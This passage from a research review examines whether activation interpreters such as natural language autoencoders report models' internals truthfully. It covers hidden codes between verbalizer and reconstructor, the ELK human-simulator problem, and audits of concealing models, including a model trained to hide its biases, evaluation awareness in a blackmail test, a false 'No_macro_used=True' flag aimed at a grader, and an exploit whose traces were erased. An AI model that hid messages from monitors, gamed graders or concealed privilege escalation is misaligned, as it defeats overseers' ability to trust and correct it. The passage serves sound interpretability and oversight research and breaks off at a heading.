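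Unfamiliar phrasing could have caused a similar drop, so Dingeto trained another reconstructor on descriptions with different sentence patterns and fact order. These descriptions shared only the slot words with the originals. Over three runs, the results stayed within about 0.05 of the earlier ones.

The comparison also shows how much a code inflates the overall score. In the standard runs, the original reconstructor scored 0.17 to 0.38 higher than the independent one on the same explanations. When Dingeto used RECAP to keep the facts readable in the subject's activations, the gap was about 0.003, and no code appeared in any of the five runs.

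Protecting just one of the story's slots prevented codes in all of them. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the unprotected slots and doesn't know why they didn't. This result comes from a single scenario and seed.

The test requires a checker independent enough not to learn the same code as the first reconstructor. A second reconstructor with the same starting weights might pick up the same associations, including hidden signals that pass between related models. A code that both could read would look like ordinary meaning.

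### Rewriting the explanations of real models

Researchers have mostly tested real NLAs by changing the explanation and keeping the reconstructor the same. If the interpreter were passing hidden information to the reconstructor through the choice or arrangement of words, paraphrasing the explanation should destroy that information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking text, in their NLAs' explanations. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the order of the bullet points, and translated the text into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but both changes removed information that the reconstructor could legitimately have used.

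Denamganaï predicted before the experiment that a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B would use a private dialect, but the prediction failed. Another model rewrote explanations of 60 conversations while trying to preserve every claim. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the angle between it and the reconstruction for a different conversation. The reconstructor picked the matching activation from 40 candidates 91.7% of the time, both before and after rewriting.

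The 2.1% is a ratio of angles, so it doesn't mean that 97.9% of the explanation is plain English. Explanations of different conversations already share a style and format, so even a value at the top of the scale wouldn't mean that all the information was lost.

Shuffling the words of an explanation caused a 15.2% loss on the same measure. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that whatever convention the pair shares concerns word order rather than word choice. But shuffled English is also harder for an ordinary reader to understand, so the loss may just reflect broken grammar. Testing an independent reconstructor would help with this too, because shuffling should lower its performance about as much if grammar explains the whole loss.

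Dingeto ran similar tests on a released Qwen verbalizer. Explanations kept 89% of their score after paraphrasing and 83% after synonym substitution, but only 37% after word shuffling. These losses can't be compared directly with Denamganaï's because they are measured on a different scale, but their order is the same.

Denamganaï found some evidence that the verbalizer and the reconstructor share a dialect. For the same amount of changed wording, the outside model's paraphrases did more damage than words the verbalizer had ranked as likely alternatives, by 0.073 (standard error 0.034). The reconstructor may just have been more familiar with the verbalizer's vocabulary, which needn't involve any false meanings. About 5% of the rewrites also moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way to another conversation's, and a person reading the rewrites could not have told which ones did.

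Among experiments on full-sized NLAs, the closest to Dingeto's independent checker is one by Audrey Anurin, which Denamganaï describes. Anurin gave one model's explanations to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but changing the reconstructor undid roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. For an NLA like Gemma's, whose FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71, this would be a loss of about 0.07 to 0.20. Some of the loss could come from private conventions, and some from differences in how the two subject models represent the same text. The experiment can't separate these causes, but the loss is large enough that paraphrase tests alone shouldn't decide whether there is a private code.

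### Why the toy pairs formed codes more readily

An NLA's reconstructor begins as a copy of the subject, so when it reads the word "forest", its activations should already resemble those the subject has for forests. In the signalling game, this is like starting with $q$ close to 1. Dingeto's reconstructor, by contrast, was a separate language model that had to learn from scratch how English words related to the activations of a tiny, unfamiliar network.

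The warm start probably helps real NLAs as well, but it can't be enough to prevent private codes, because Dingeto's pairs had one too. It may even have encouraged the codes. Its descriptions covered the whole story, including facts that weren't in the activation, so the verbalizer learned to fill every slot, guessing when the activation lacked the information. Those guesses could then be used as code.

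Real NLAs have a similar weakness in their details. Anthropic's training also penalises the verbalizer for drifting from a reference model's wording, and Dingeto describes no such penalty. If the reference is the warm-started verbalizer reading the same activation, as is usual in this kind of training, the extra penalty for always writing "market" instead of "forest" is proportional to

$$\ln \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{forest})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{market})}$$

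When the reference gives "forest" a probability of 0.90 and "market" 0.01, the extra penalty for writing "market" instead of "forest" is substantial, at $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. It is zero when the reference gives both words the same probability. The penalty therefore discourages codes in content the verbalizer could already get right after the warm start, usually the general theme, but it gives true details no advantage over equally plausible false ones.

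Vocabulary also matters, because a place in the toy stories is one of 12 interchangeable words, and reassigning one changes little else. An ordinary explanation that mentions a forest also mentions related things such as trees, paths and animals, so a code for "forest" would have to change all of them consistently or conflict with the rest of the text.

Dingeto's experiment with Pythia-160M, a small but real language model, lies between the toy networks and the larger NLAs. The reader was again a separate model. At a threshold of 0.02, 48% of the context words in the explanations were grounded, but only 6% were true. That looks like a code, but Dingeto measured grounding only with the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer, so some of these words could have been near misses. The result also depends on the threshold, since only 15% of the words were grounded at 0.10.

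Longer training doesn't explain why the toy pairs formed codes and the larger ones apparently didn't. The toy codes formed under a simple procedure, and on Pythia two rounds of selecting the verbalizer's best samples were enough to produce false wording that affected the score. Training length matters more for whether larger pairs might form codes later. In some of Anthropic's early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even as rising FVE showed that the pair was communicating better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the warm start in response and have not seen hidden encoding in their runs since, but they think enough optimisation would probably produce it.

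When the text became garbled, the problem was at least visible. A penalty that keeps the wording close to ordinary English prevents the garbling, so any code that formed under the penalty would tend to be fluent and therefore harder to notice.

### What paraphrase tests cannot rule out

A paraphrase preserves a sentence's claims, including false ones. Suppose a verbalizer consistently writes "market" for forests. A paraphrase might change the word to "bazaar", and a French translation might change it to "marché". A reconstructor that responds to the idea of a market would still recover the forest, and the score would hardly change. The tests can detect codes that depend on particular words or their order, but a code built from false ideas would pass them all. Dingeto's independent reconstructor would catch such a code because it never learned to associate markets with forests.

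Rewrites may also leave some of the text unchanged. In the one paraphrase that Denamganaï describes in detail, both quotations from the original explanation survived, so any code inside them would have survived too. Quotations are a likely place for a code because NLAs often invent them. The rewriting model and the verbalizer also both came from the Qwen2.5-7B family. The rewriting model had not trained with the NLA, but it could have inherited the same associations as the verbalizer and chosen replacement words that preserved them.

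A low average loss is also weak evidence about rare cases. If a verbalizer used a code only for a few unusual states, a test on ordinary text would probably contain none of them. The damaging 5% of rewrites would be a sensible place to look for such a code, although the damage may have innocent explanations.

Dingeto's audit provides some evidence against extensive codes in the released Qwen verbalizer. A code has to affect the reconstruction, and the audit detected such an effect for only a small share of specific claims, so codes that attach to single claims are probably rare. The audit could still miss a code spread thinly over many claims, because reversing one claim at a time would barely disturb it.

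The distinction matters for the NLA with the false start, because its high score could come from either a few true words or a code. Earlier evidence cited in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) favours the true words. Removing an explanation's last paragraph, which describes the final token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs has little effect.

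One of Zhang and Turner's results makes a private code more plausible. After the warm start, the verbalizer predicted Claude's false descriptions almost as well as another verbalizer predicted the honest ones, with a loss of 1.43 compared with 1.39. Zhang and Turner don't know why. The falsehoods may have been fairly regular, with similar texts tending to get similar false claims. But much of the loss may also reflect grammar, format and the correctly quoted last words, which were similar in both sets.

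An independent reconstructor could help show whether the information in the false-start NLA's explanations is carried by a few true words or by a code made of the false claims. Researchers could train it on accurate descriptions of other texts, then give it the NLA's explanations with and without the paragraph about the final token. If a few true words carry the information, the new reconstructor should do nearly as well as the original, and both should fail without that paragraph. If the false claims form a code, the original should get useful information from the first two paragraphs that the new one can't.

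## Whether a truthful interpreter can be told from one that says what its checker expects

An interpreter can be right on every case researchers can check and still be wrong on the cases they built it for. This problem is older than activation oracles and NLAs. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but people can't observe. Researchers usually call this problem ELK, after the paper's title.

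### The diamond and the two reporters

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's devices while the owner watches the room through a camera. The system relies on a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. But some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

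The predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without computing internally that a screen was going up, and in this sense it knows about the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The predictor serves as the subject, the reporter as the interpreter, and the people who supply the training answers as the checker.

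People can only supply reliable answers for situations they understand, and at least two reporters would fit those answers perfectly. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's own representation of the diamond into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Training answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
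|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs up a crude photograph of it | No | No | No |
| A thief fakes the video perfectly | None available | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which is missing from the training data because nobody watching could label it correctly. They earn the same reward on the first three rows, so more examples like those wouldn't distinguish them.

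Labelling errors favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If a fake fools the labellers in 5 cases out of 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 995. Careful labelling can at best make their scores equal.

### Training strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. One player proposes a training strategy, and the other describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. A single coherent counterexample, however unlikely, defeats the strategy. The counterexamples therefore show that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

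One strategy is to get better labels from a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now loses reward.

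But a reporter could instead imitate an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would answer correctly about everything the operator could stage, and would fail only when the AI system used a trick outside human knowledge, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. Teaching people more, perhaps with AI assistants, would reduce the number of such tricks but not eliminate them. Training may also discover useful regularities more efficiently than any explanation could teach them to people.

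Another strategy is to penalise complicated reporters. This should favour a direct translator, which only needs to locate a few concepts, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But translation can become more complicated as predictors grow, while simulating a person does not, so the penalty could eventually favour the human simulator. Suppose simulating a person takes 1,000 units of description. Translation might take 200 units if the predictor represents whole objects, but 5,000 if it represents individual atoms and the reporter has to work out which of them make up a diamond.

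A subtler strategy would penalise reporters for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to work out that the thief takes the diamond before it can work out what the camera shows afterwards. A direct translator can therefore answer early, while a human simulator has to wait for the finished video.

The counterexample is a thief who first takes control of the camera and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the thief controls the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not it is stolen. A reporter can save computation by answering as soon as it can determine either what people will believe or whether the diamond will be safe. It will therefore say "yes, the diamond is safe" before the theft.

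### Prizes and a proof

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for new strategies. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals, most of which explored approaches the organisers had already considered. The contest paid out $274,000 for ideas that survived, or nearly survived, the counterexamples known at the time. The organisers then found new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

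One family of proposals closely resembles the later design of NLAs. It rewards the reporter when its answers help a second model with some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's activations. A true description seems like an efficient way to convey what the predictor has computed, so the reward should favor honest answers.

The simple counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its phrasing. Removing the phrasing doesn't fully solve this, because the reporter can also encode information in its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial further assumption that a reporter could do this, and gave prizes to proposals that failed only against this harder version. Dingeto's toy verbalizers later did something similar in practice, when their false words came to carry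 information for their reconstructor.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of the argument. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. Their version of the human simulator is the *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct. The evaluator may be a person or some other procedure.

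They prove two results about agents that are robustly capable, meaning that they earn as much reward as possible in every situation considered:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every such agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator.

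The second result matters more for interpreters, because it holds even with perfect labels. But it shows only a possibility, not how likely it is. Real training also lacks the indifference the result assumes, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reaches some solutions more easily than others. Nobody knows which of the two reporters it would favour. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't cover the case where the agent has no concept that matches "diamond".

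The impossibility result applies to strategies that judge an agent only by its behaviour, so the natural alternative is to look inside the agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. But if the interpreter is a trained language model, the same problem applies to it, because researchers have trained it on the cases they could check.

### When the text alone is enough

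Text inversion gives an activation oracle a shortcut much like the human simulator's. The oracle can recover the nearby text from the activations and answer as a sensible reader of that text would. It is already a capable reader, and most of its training examples reward it for recovering nearby words.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers convey *privileged* information, which one can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They studied Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an unmodified model, and LIT, the trained reader from LatentQA.

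First they repeated a standard test with a new baseline. The subject reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the subject's activations. The baseline was the same language model, given the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 0.64 over six such tasks, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. Patchscopes scored lowest with both models, even though it was marked correct if any of its many outputs contained the answer.

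Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method also averaged 0.64, so the activations preserved enough of the text to explain LIT's average score. The test can't establish whether LIT itself works by recovering the text.

A better test needs facts that the subject knows and the verbalizer doesn't. The researchers fine-tuned subjects on three versions of biographies of imaginary people. In the first, the facts suited the names, so someone with an Italian-sounding name tended to come from Italy. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, they invented both the people and the facts, including the names of the countries. The table shows how often each method gave the right country with Llama.

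| Biographies | No activations | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts suit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shuffled version shows that LIT was mostly guessing from names, so its 0.72 is not good evidence that it reads the subject's knowledge. When LIT received activations from a subject that had learned the shuffled facts, it gave the original facts, which that subject had not learned, more accurately than the shuffled ones.

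The researchers also tested the reverse case, in which the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the subject hadn't. A faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report, but LIT gave "correct" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. The lower figures are weak evidence, because each question had at most ten possible answers and a random guess would be right at least 10% of the time. The higher ones suggest that the verbalizer recognised the person and answered from its own knowledge.

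The verbalizer may not have caused all of these failures. The researchers fitted a linear probe to activations from a subject that had learned the invented facts, and it was right only 18% to 38% of the time for people who weren't in its training data. The facts may have been hard for any method to extract. The experiments also used models of about 8 billion parameters. The more broadly trained oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did recover some privileged facts from similar biographies.

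### Keeping the text and changing what lies behind it

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave the released oracle for Qwen3-32B several tasks that it couldn't solve by repeating the nearby text. In the most informative one, the subject worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. For example, a complete puzzle might give the length and width of a swimming pool, while the incomplete version gave only the floor area. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the subject's reasoning on the complete puzzles and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. They then asked the oracle whether the subject was missing information.

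| Prompt | Phrase the oracle reads from | Oracle says information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Taken from the complete run | 59% |
| Incomplete | Taken from the complete run | 57% |
| Incomplete | Taken from the incomplete run | 78% |

Changing the prompt while keeping the phrase altered the verdict in only 1 of 54 cases, but changing the phrase while keeping the prompt raised the share by 21 percentage points. So the oracle's answer depended much more on the local wording than on the subject's situation, and the oracle never named the missing fact correctly. However, the paper doesn't report a probe on the same activations, so the neutral phrases may have carried little trace of the problem.

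The oracle also failed to predict the answers to arithmetic problems just before the subject wrote them. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8369. But the activations came from halfway through the network, and the subject may compute the answer only in later layers.

In the sycophancy test, the oracle had to distinguish answers that followed a user's stated preference from answers that didn't. It reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, where chance is 0.50. If this figure comes from the ten conversations of each type that the researchers describe, its standard error is about 0.13, which makes it compatible with both chance and the 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues reported for the original oracle on another sycophancy test.

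The results were more mixed when the researchers asked the oracle why the subject was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It gave a correct and specific reason in about 10% of 2,300 such moments. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

To see where the correct answers came from, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases to introduce a different mistake, but left the words unchanged at the point where the oracle read. The oracle changed its answer correctly in 8 of them, each time repeating a keyword from just before that point. In one case, the subject had been checking that 17 × 23 is 391. The edited version checked only the last digit, and the oracle said that the subject was unsure beyond the last digit, but the phrase "units digit" had just appeared in the text.

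An oracle can also satisfy a checker by giving vague answers. In a separate sample, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were generic, such as a statement that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true for nearly any difficult sum.

What would count as reading the activation rather than the text? An activation depends on the text so far, $x$, and on the subject's weights, $w$:

$$h = f_w(x)$$

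If the text stays the same, the activation can differ only if the weights differ or someone interferes with the computation. If an interpreter's answer changes correctly in either case, the interpreter must be getting information from the activation that the text doesn't supply.

Both kinds of test have produced positive results. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model towards talking like a pirate, so weakly that its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model reading the text did not. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). On identical text, the released NLA verbalizers named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

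Text inversion can't explain that difference. However, these may be easy cases, because steering adds a fixed direction to the activations, and Jakkli and colleagues cite evidence that training a model organism may have a similar effect. Such a signal is probably much easier to detect than a passing suspicion in an ordinary model.

A different control, asking the question without supplying any activation, shows how much the interpreter can answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues did this with topics that Chinese models avoid, and the oracle sometimes revealed more without the activation than with it. The oracle was itself a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it already knew the censored facts. The conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this control as a standard check.

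### Claims about the input, the activation and the plan

How far we can check an interpreter's claim depends on what the claim is about. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, truths that the activation itself settles, and truths about the model's whole process, such as its plans. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a contract, and the interpreter's explanation makes one claim of each type.

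| Claim | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the contract contains a penalty clause | Read the contract | Very little |
| Encoding: the activation represents the clause as unfair | Fit a probe, steer the model, or compare models on the same text | Whether the subject uses the information |
| Plan: the model intends to leave the clause out | See what it writes, or change the activation and see whether the summary changes | Plans that the model drops or never gets a chance to carry out |

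Most of the large tests concern input claims, because a judge model can easily compare thousands of them with a transcript. They include Denamganaï's comparisons of true accounts with altered ones and the tests that produced the published error rates for NLA explanations. The standard test that Li and colleagues criticised requires only general knowledge in addition to the input. An interpreter that reconstructed the text and commented on it sensibly would do very well on all of these tests. Good results on input claims therefore can't distinguish it from an interpreter that also reports the subject's internal state.

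Claims about what a model encodes have fewer tests, and most of these use something researchers planted, such as an invented biography, a secret word or a steering direction. The tests need to check for omissions as well as false statements. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that failed to name a particular concept after fine-tuning. An ordinary oracle could still recover the concept, and a linear classifier could still find it inside the fine-tuned oracles. Those oracles were usually confident, so their confidence did not reveal the omission.

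Claims about a model's plans matter most to auditors and have the least evidence behind them. Even a simple question can bias the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and averaged over both orders of the two words because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. Averaging removes that bias, but it can't show whether the resulting preference reflects a belief. The model may not even represent its situation in those terms.

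Researchers can check some plans once the model acts on them, as in Anthropic's rhyme experiment. A larger test could collect cases in which a good reader of the text would predict the wrong action and see whether the interpreter predicts the right one. Li and colleagues propose a similar test for knowledge, using questions that the subject and the verbalizer would answer differently. An interpreter that only repeated what the text suggests would fail. But the test could include only plans that the model carries out while researchers are watching, so it would miss a plan to behave differently once they stop.

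## What interpreters have reported about subjects that conceal something

Interpreters have reported several things that their subjects didn't say, including a planted motive, a suspicion that a conversation was a test, and a trick aimed at a grader. Some of these subjects had learned to keep a secret. Others only left something out, which may not have been concealment. The strength of each report depends largely on whether researchers had an independent record of the truth and whether the interpreter could have found the answer outside the subject's activations.

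### A motive that researchers planted

The hidden-objective audit used the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study supposedly lists 52 preferences that all reward models share, including a harmless liking for recipes that include chocolate and a harmful aversion to telling people to see a doctor. A second stage of training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

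Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know the earlier paper that introduced this model organism. The agent could talk to the subject and, depending on the run, could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the subject's training data. It then had to submit a report on the root cause of the subject's odd behaviour. To succeed, the report had to go beyond noticing the chocolate and establish that the subject knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study.

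According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the subject to show one of its quirks, ran the NLA on the response, and found explanations that described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The NLA helped mainly by supplying that connection, since it didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found.

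A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for one investigation, but an auditor can run an agent many times. If ten runs were independent, at least one would succeed 72% to 80% of the time, compared with less than about 26% without an NLA. The auditor would still have to pick out the one or two correct reports among the ten, with no planted answer to check them against.

The NLA also didn't help when the agent could search only the pretraining documents, because the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The audit therefore supports using NLAs where the incriminating data is missing or very rare, which Anthropic considers the realistic case.

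I have some doubts about the grading. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric from earlier work. The researchers thought this rubric gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. Then they tuned the rubric on 22 reports until the grader agreed with their verdicts. The clause is reasonable, since an agent that reads a motive from an activation has found the motive, but it favours the tool under test. Agreement on the 22 reports used for tuning is also weak evidence that the grader would agree with the researchers on the others.

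The verbalizer and reconstructor both started as copies of the concealing model. The verbalizer therefore began with weights trained to hide these biases from users, but it described them anyway. Training a model to conceal something in conversation evidently doesn't necessarily stop a copy of it from revealing the same thing in another role. This is encouraging because auditors of a production model would probably build the interpreter the same way.

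The NLA's own training text never mentioned the invented study, so the verbalizer got it either from the activations or from its own memory. An auditor who only wants to learn that the motive exists may not care which, since either would reveal it. But the difference matters to an auditor who asks whether the motive was active in a particular response.

On nine test prompts, mentions of the motive generally became more common as NLA training went on. They also spiked about halfway through, and the researchers don't know why.

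### Secret words

The released verbalizers could not have memorized the secret words in Torrielli and colleagues' models, because they were trained to interpret only the original models, not the fine-tuned copies. Across all 12 copies, the explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. When the copies were given the same text, the explanations for one copy almost never contained another copy's word.

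I think this is the cleanest demonstration so far that an interpreter can report something a subject conceals. It is also an easy case, because the secret is a single concrete noun, such as "moon", and is presumably in the subject's activations nearly all the time, since the subject has to keep hinting at it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the task more like an audit, in which nobody knows the secret word. They tested 20 secret-keeping versions of Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts each. For each prompt, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) explained one activation from the token that opens the model's reply, and a judge model used that explanation to make three guesses at the word.

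The NLA's explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the reply than anywhere else. For six of the words, the NLA also did better on activations from an earlier layer than on activations from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. An auditor who read the wrong token or layer could have concluded that the model had no secret.

Torrielli and colleagues studied how to choose which tokens to explain. On three of their four datasets, explaining only 5% of tokens turned up an explanation about the threat 95.8% as often as explaining all of them. The method ranks tokens by chat structure alone, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the start of the reply. But the researchers derived the ranking from transcripts in which a judge had already marked the relevant explanations, and someone looking for an unknown kind of secret wouldn't have those labels.

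### Suspecting a test

Nobody deliberately trained Claude Opus 4.6 to suspect that it is being tested, so there is no known answer to check explanations of that suspicion against. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript it didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

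To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each. A judge model marked the transcript if any of the explanations showed awareness of a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it would do something destructive while coding. For ordinary conversations on claude.ai, the figure was under 1%. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never voiced any suspicion.

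Since the researchers couldn't observe what the model believed, they changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the readings followed.

- They compared tests with real use. Besides the claude.ai conversations, they looked at 50 internal coding sessions. The NLA flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model with a direction computed from two matched prompts, one of which said that the model was undergoing testing. Adding the direction raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the awareness.
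- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

The readings moved as predicted every time, but an interpreter could produce the same results by text inversion, whatever the subject suspected. The text differs between tests and real use, and rewriting the prompts also changes it. The researchers speculate that a verbalizer is less able to add its own inferences because it receives only one activation, but one activation can hold a lot about the preceding text.

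Steering has a different weakness, which is that when researchers add a "testing" direction, the verbalizer may only be detecting what they added. Subtracting the direction is more informative. It lowered the reading even though nothing had been added, which suggests that ordinary readings depend at least partly on something the subject represents about testing.

A model can represent a test without suspecting that someone is watching. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model could recognise a famous benchmark as a student recognises an old exam question, without concluding anything about its situation. I suspect a good part of the 26% is recognition of this kind.

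The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each explanation had an independent chance $q$ of showing awareness, the share of flagged transcripts would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

A share of 26% then corresponds to a $q$ of only about 0.6%. At that $q$, sampling 10 tokens would flag about 6% of transcripts and sampling 100 would flag about 45%. Explanations from one transcript aren't independent, so the actual changes would probably be smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is arbitrary and that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

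The blackmail test, one of the few places where the researchers had something close to ground truth, shows that the readings can also be too low. Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion openly more often than the NLA detected it. The statement took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so the 50 randomly sampled tokens mostly fell outside it. But even tokens right next to the statement had explanations with no sign of suspicion.

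Newer models provide more transcripts in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested, and each one can be used to check whether an interpreter finds that suspicion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

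*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes another measure of awareness, used in the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 26% for Opus 4.6, because the transcripts, the scoring and the threshold all differ. A score of 6 or more also doesn't require the awareness to be unspoken.

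According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An audit's results will be too optimistic if the model behaves better because it suspects a test, and too pessimistic if it misbehaves because it takes the scenario for fiction. A judge can't establish just by reading that a model "connects the awareness to a choice", because that is a causal claim. Suppressing the awareness by steering and counting how many choices change would be better evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists among its limitations that the awareness may be more common than the company believes.

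### Tricks aimed at a grader

In a training transcript from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions to complete a task without macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's output.

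Of these cases, this one comes closest to deception in the strict sense of a falsehood that serves an aim. The model certainly wrote a falsehood, because it flagged the script as having no macro and the script contains one. But we depend on the NLA for evidence of the aim, and the verbalizer might well have guessed it from the transcript, as a human reader might. The model may instead have written the flag honestly, as a statement of what it meant to do, and then failed to do it.

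This case needs a comparison with honest transcripts, because NLAs are known to confabulate and a single transcript can't provide a false-alarm rate. If the NLA also described a truthful "No_macro_used=True" as a trick, its description of the false one would be very weak evidence.

Bazzani and Mossing describe two further cases from Anthropic's system cards. An early version of Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain higher privileges on a system and then removed the evidence. Here too, the transcript shows the act, and the NLA explanations add the motive by describing the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as deliberately innocuous-looking.

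The other case comes from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In some examples, NLA explanations suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. This is better evidence that the verbalizer was reading the activation, because the text offered fewer hints. But training tasks usually have graders, and a verbalizer that started from a related model might also have learned to expect one.

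### Invented results

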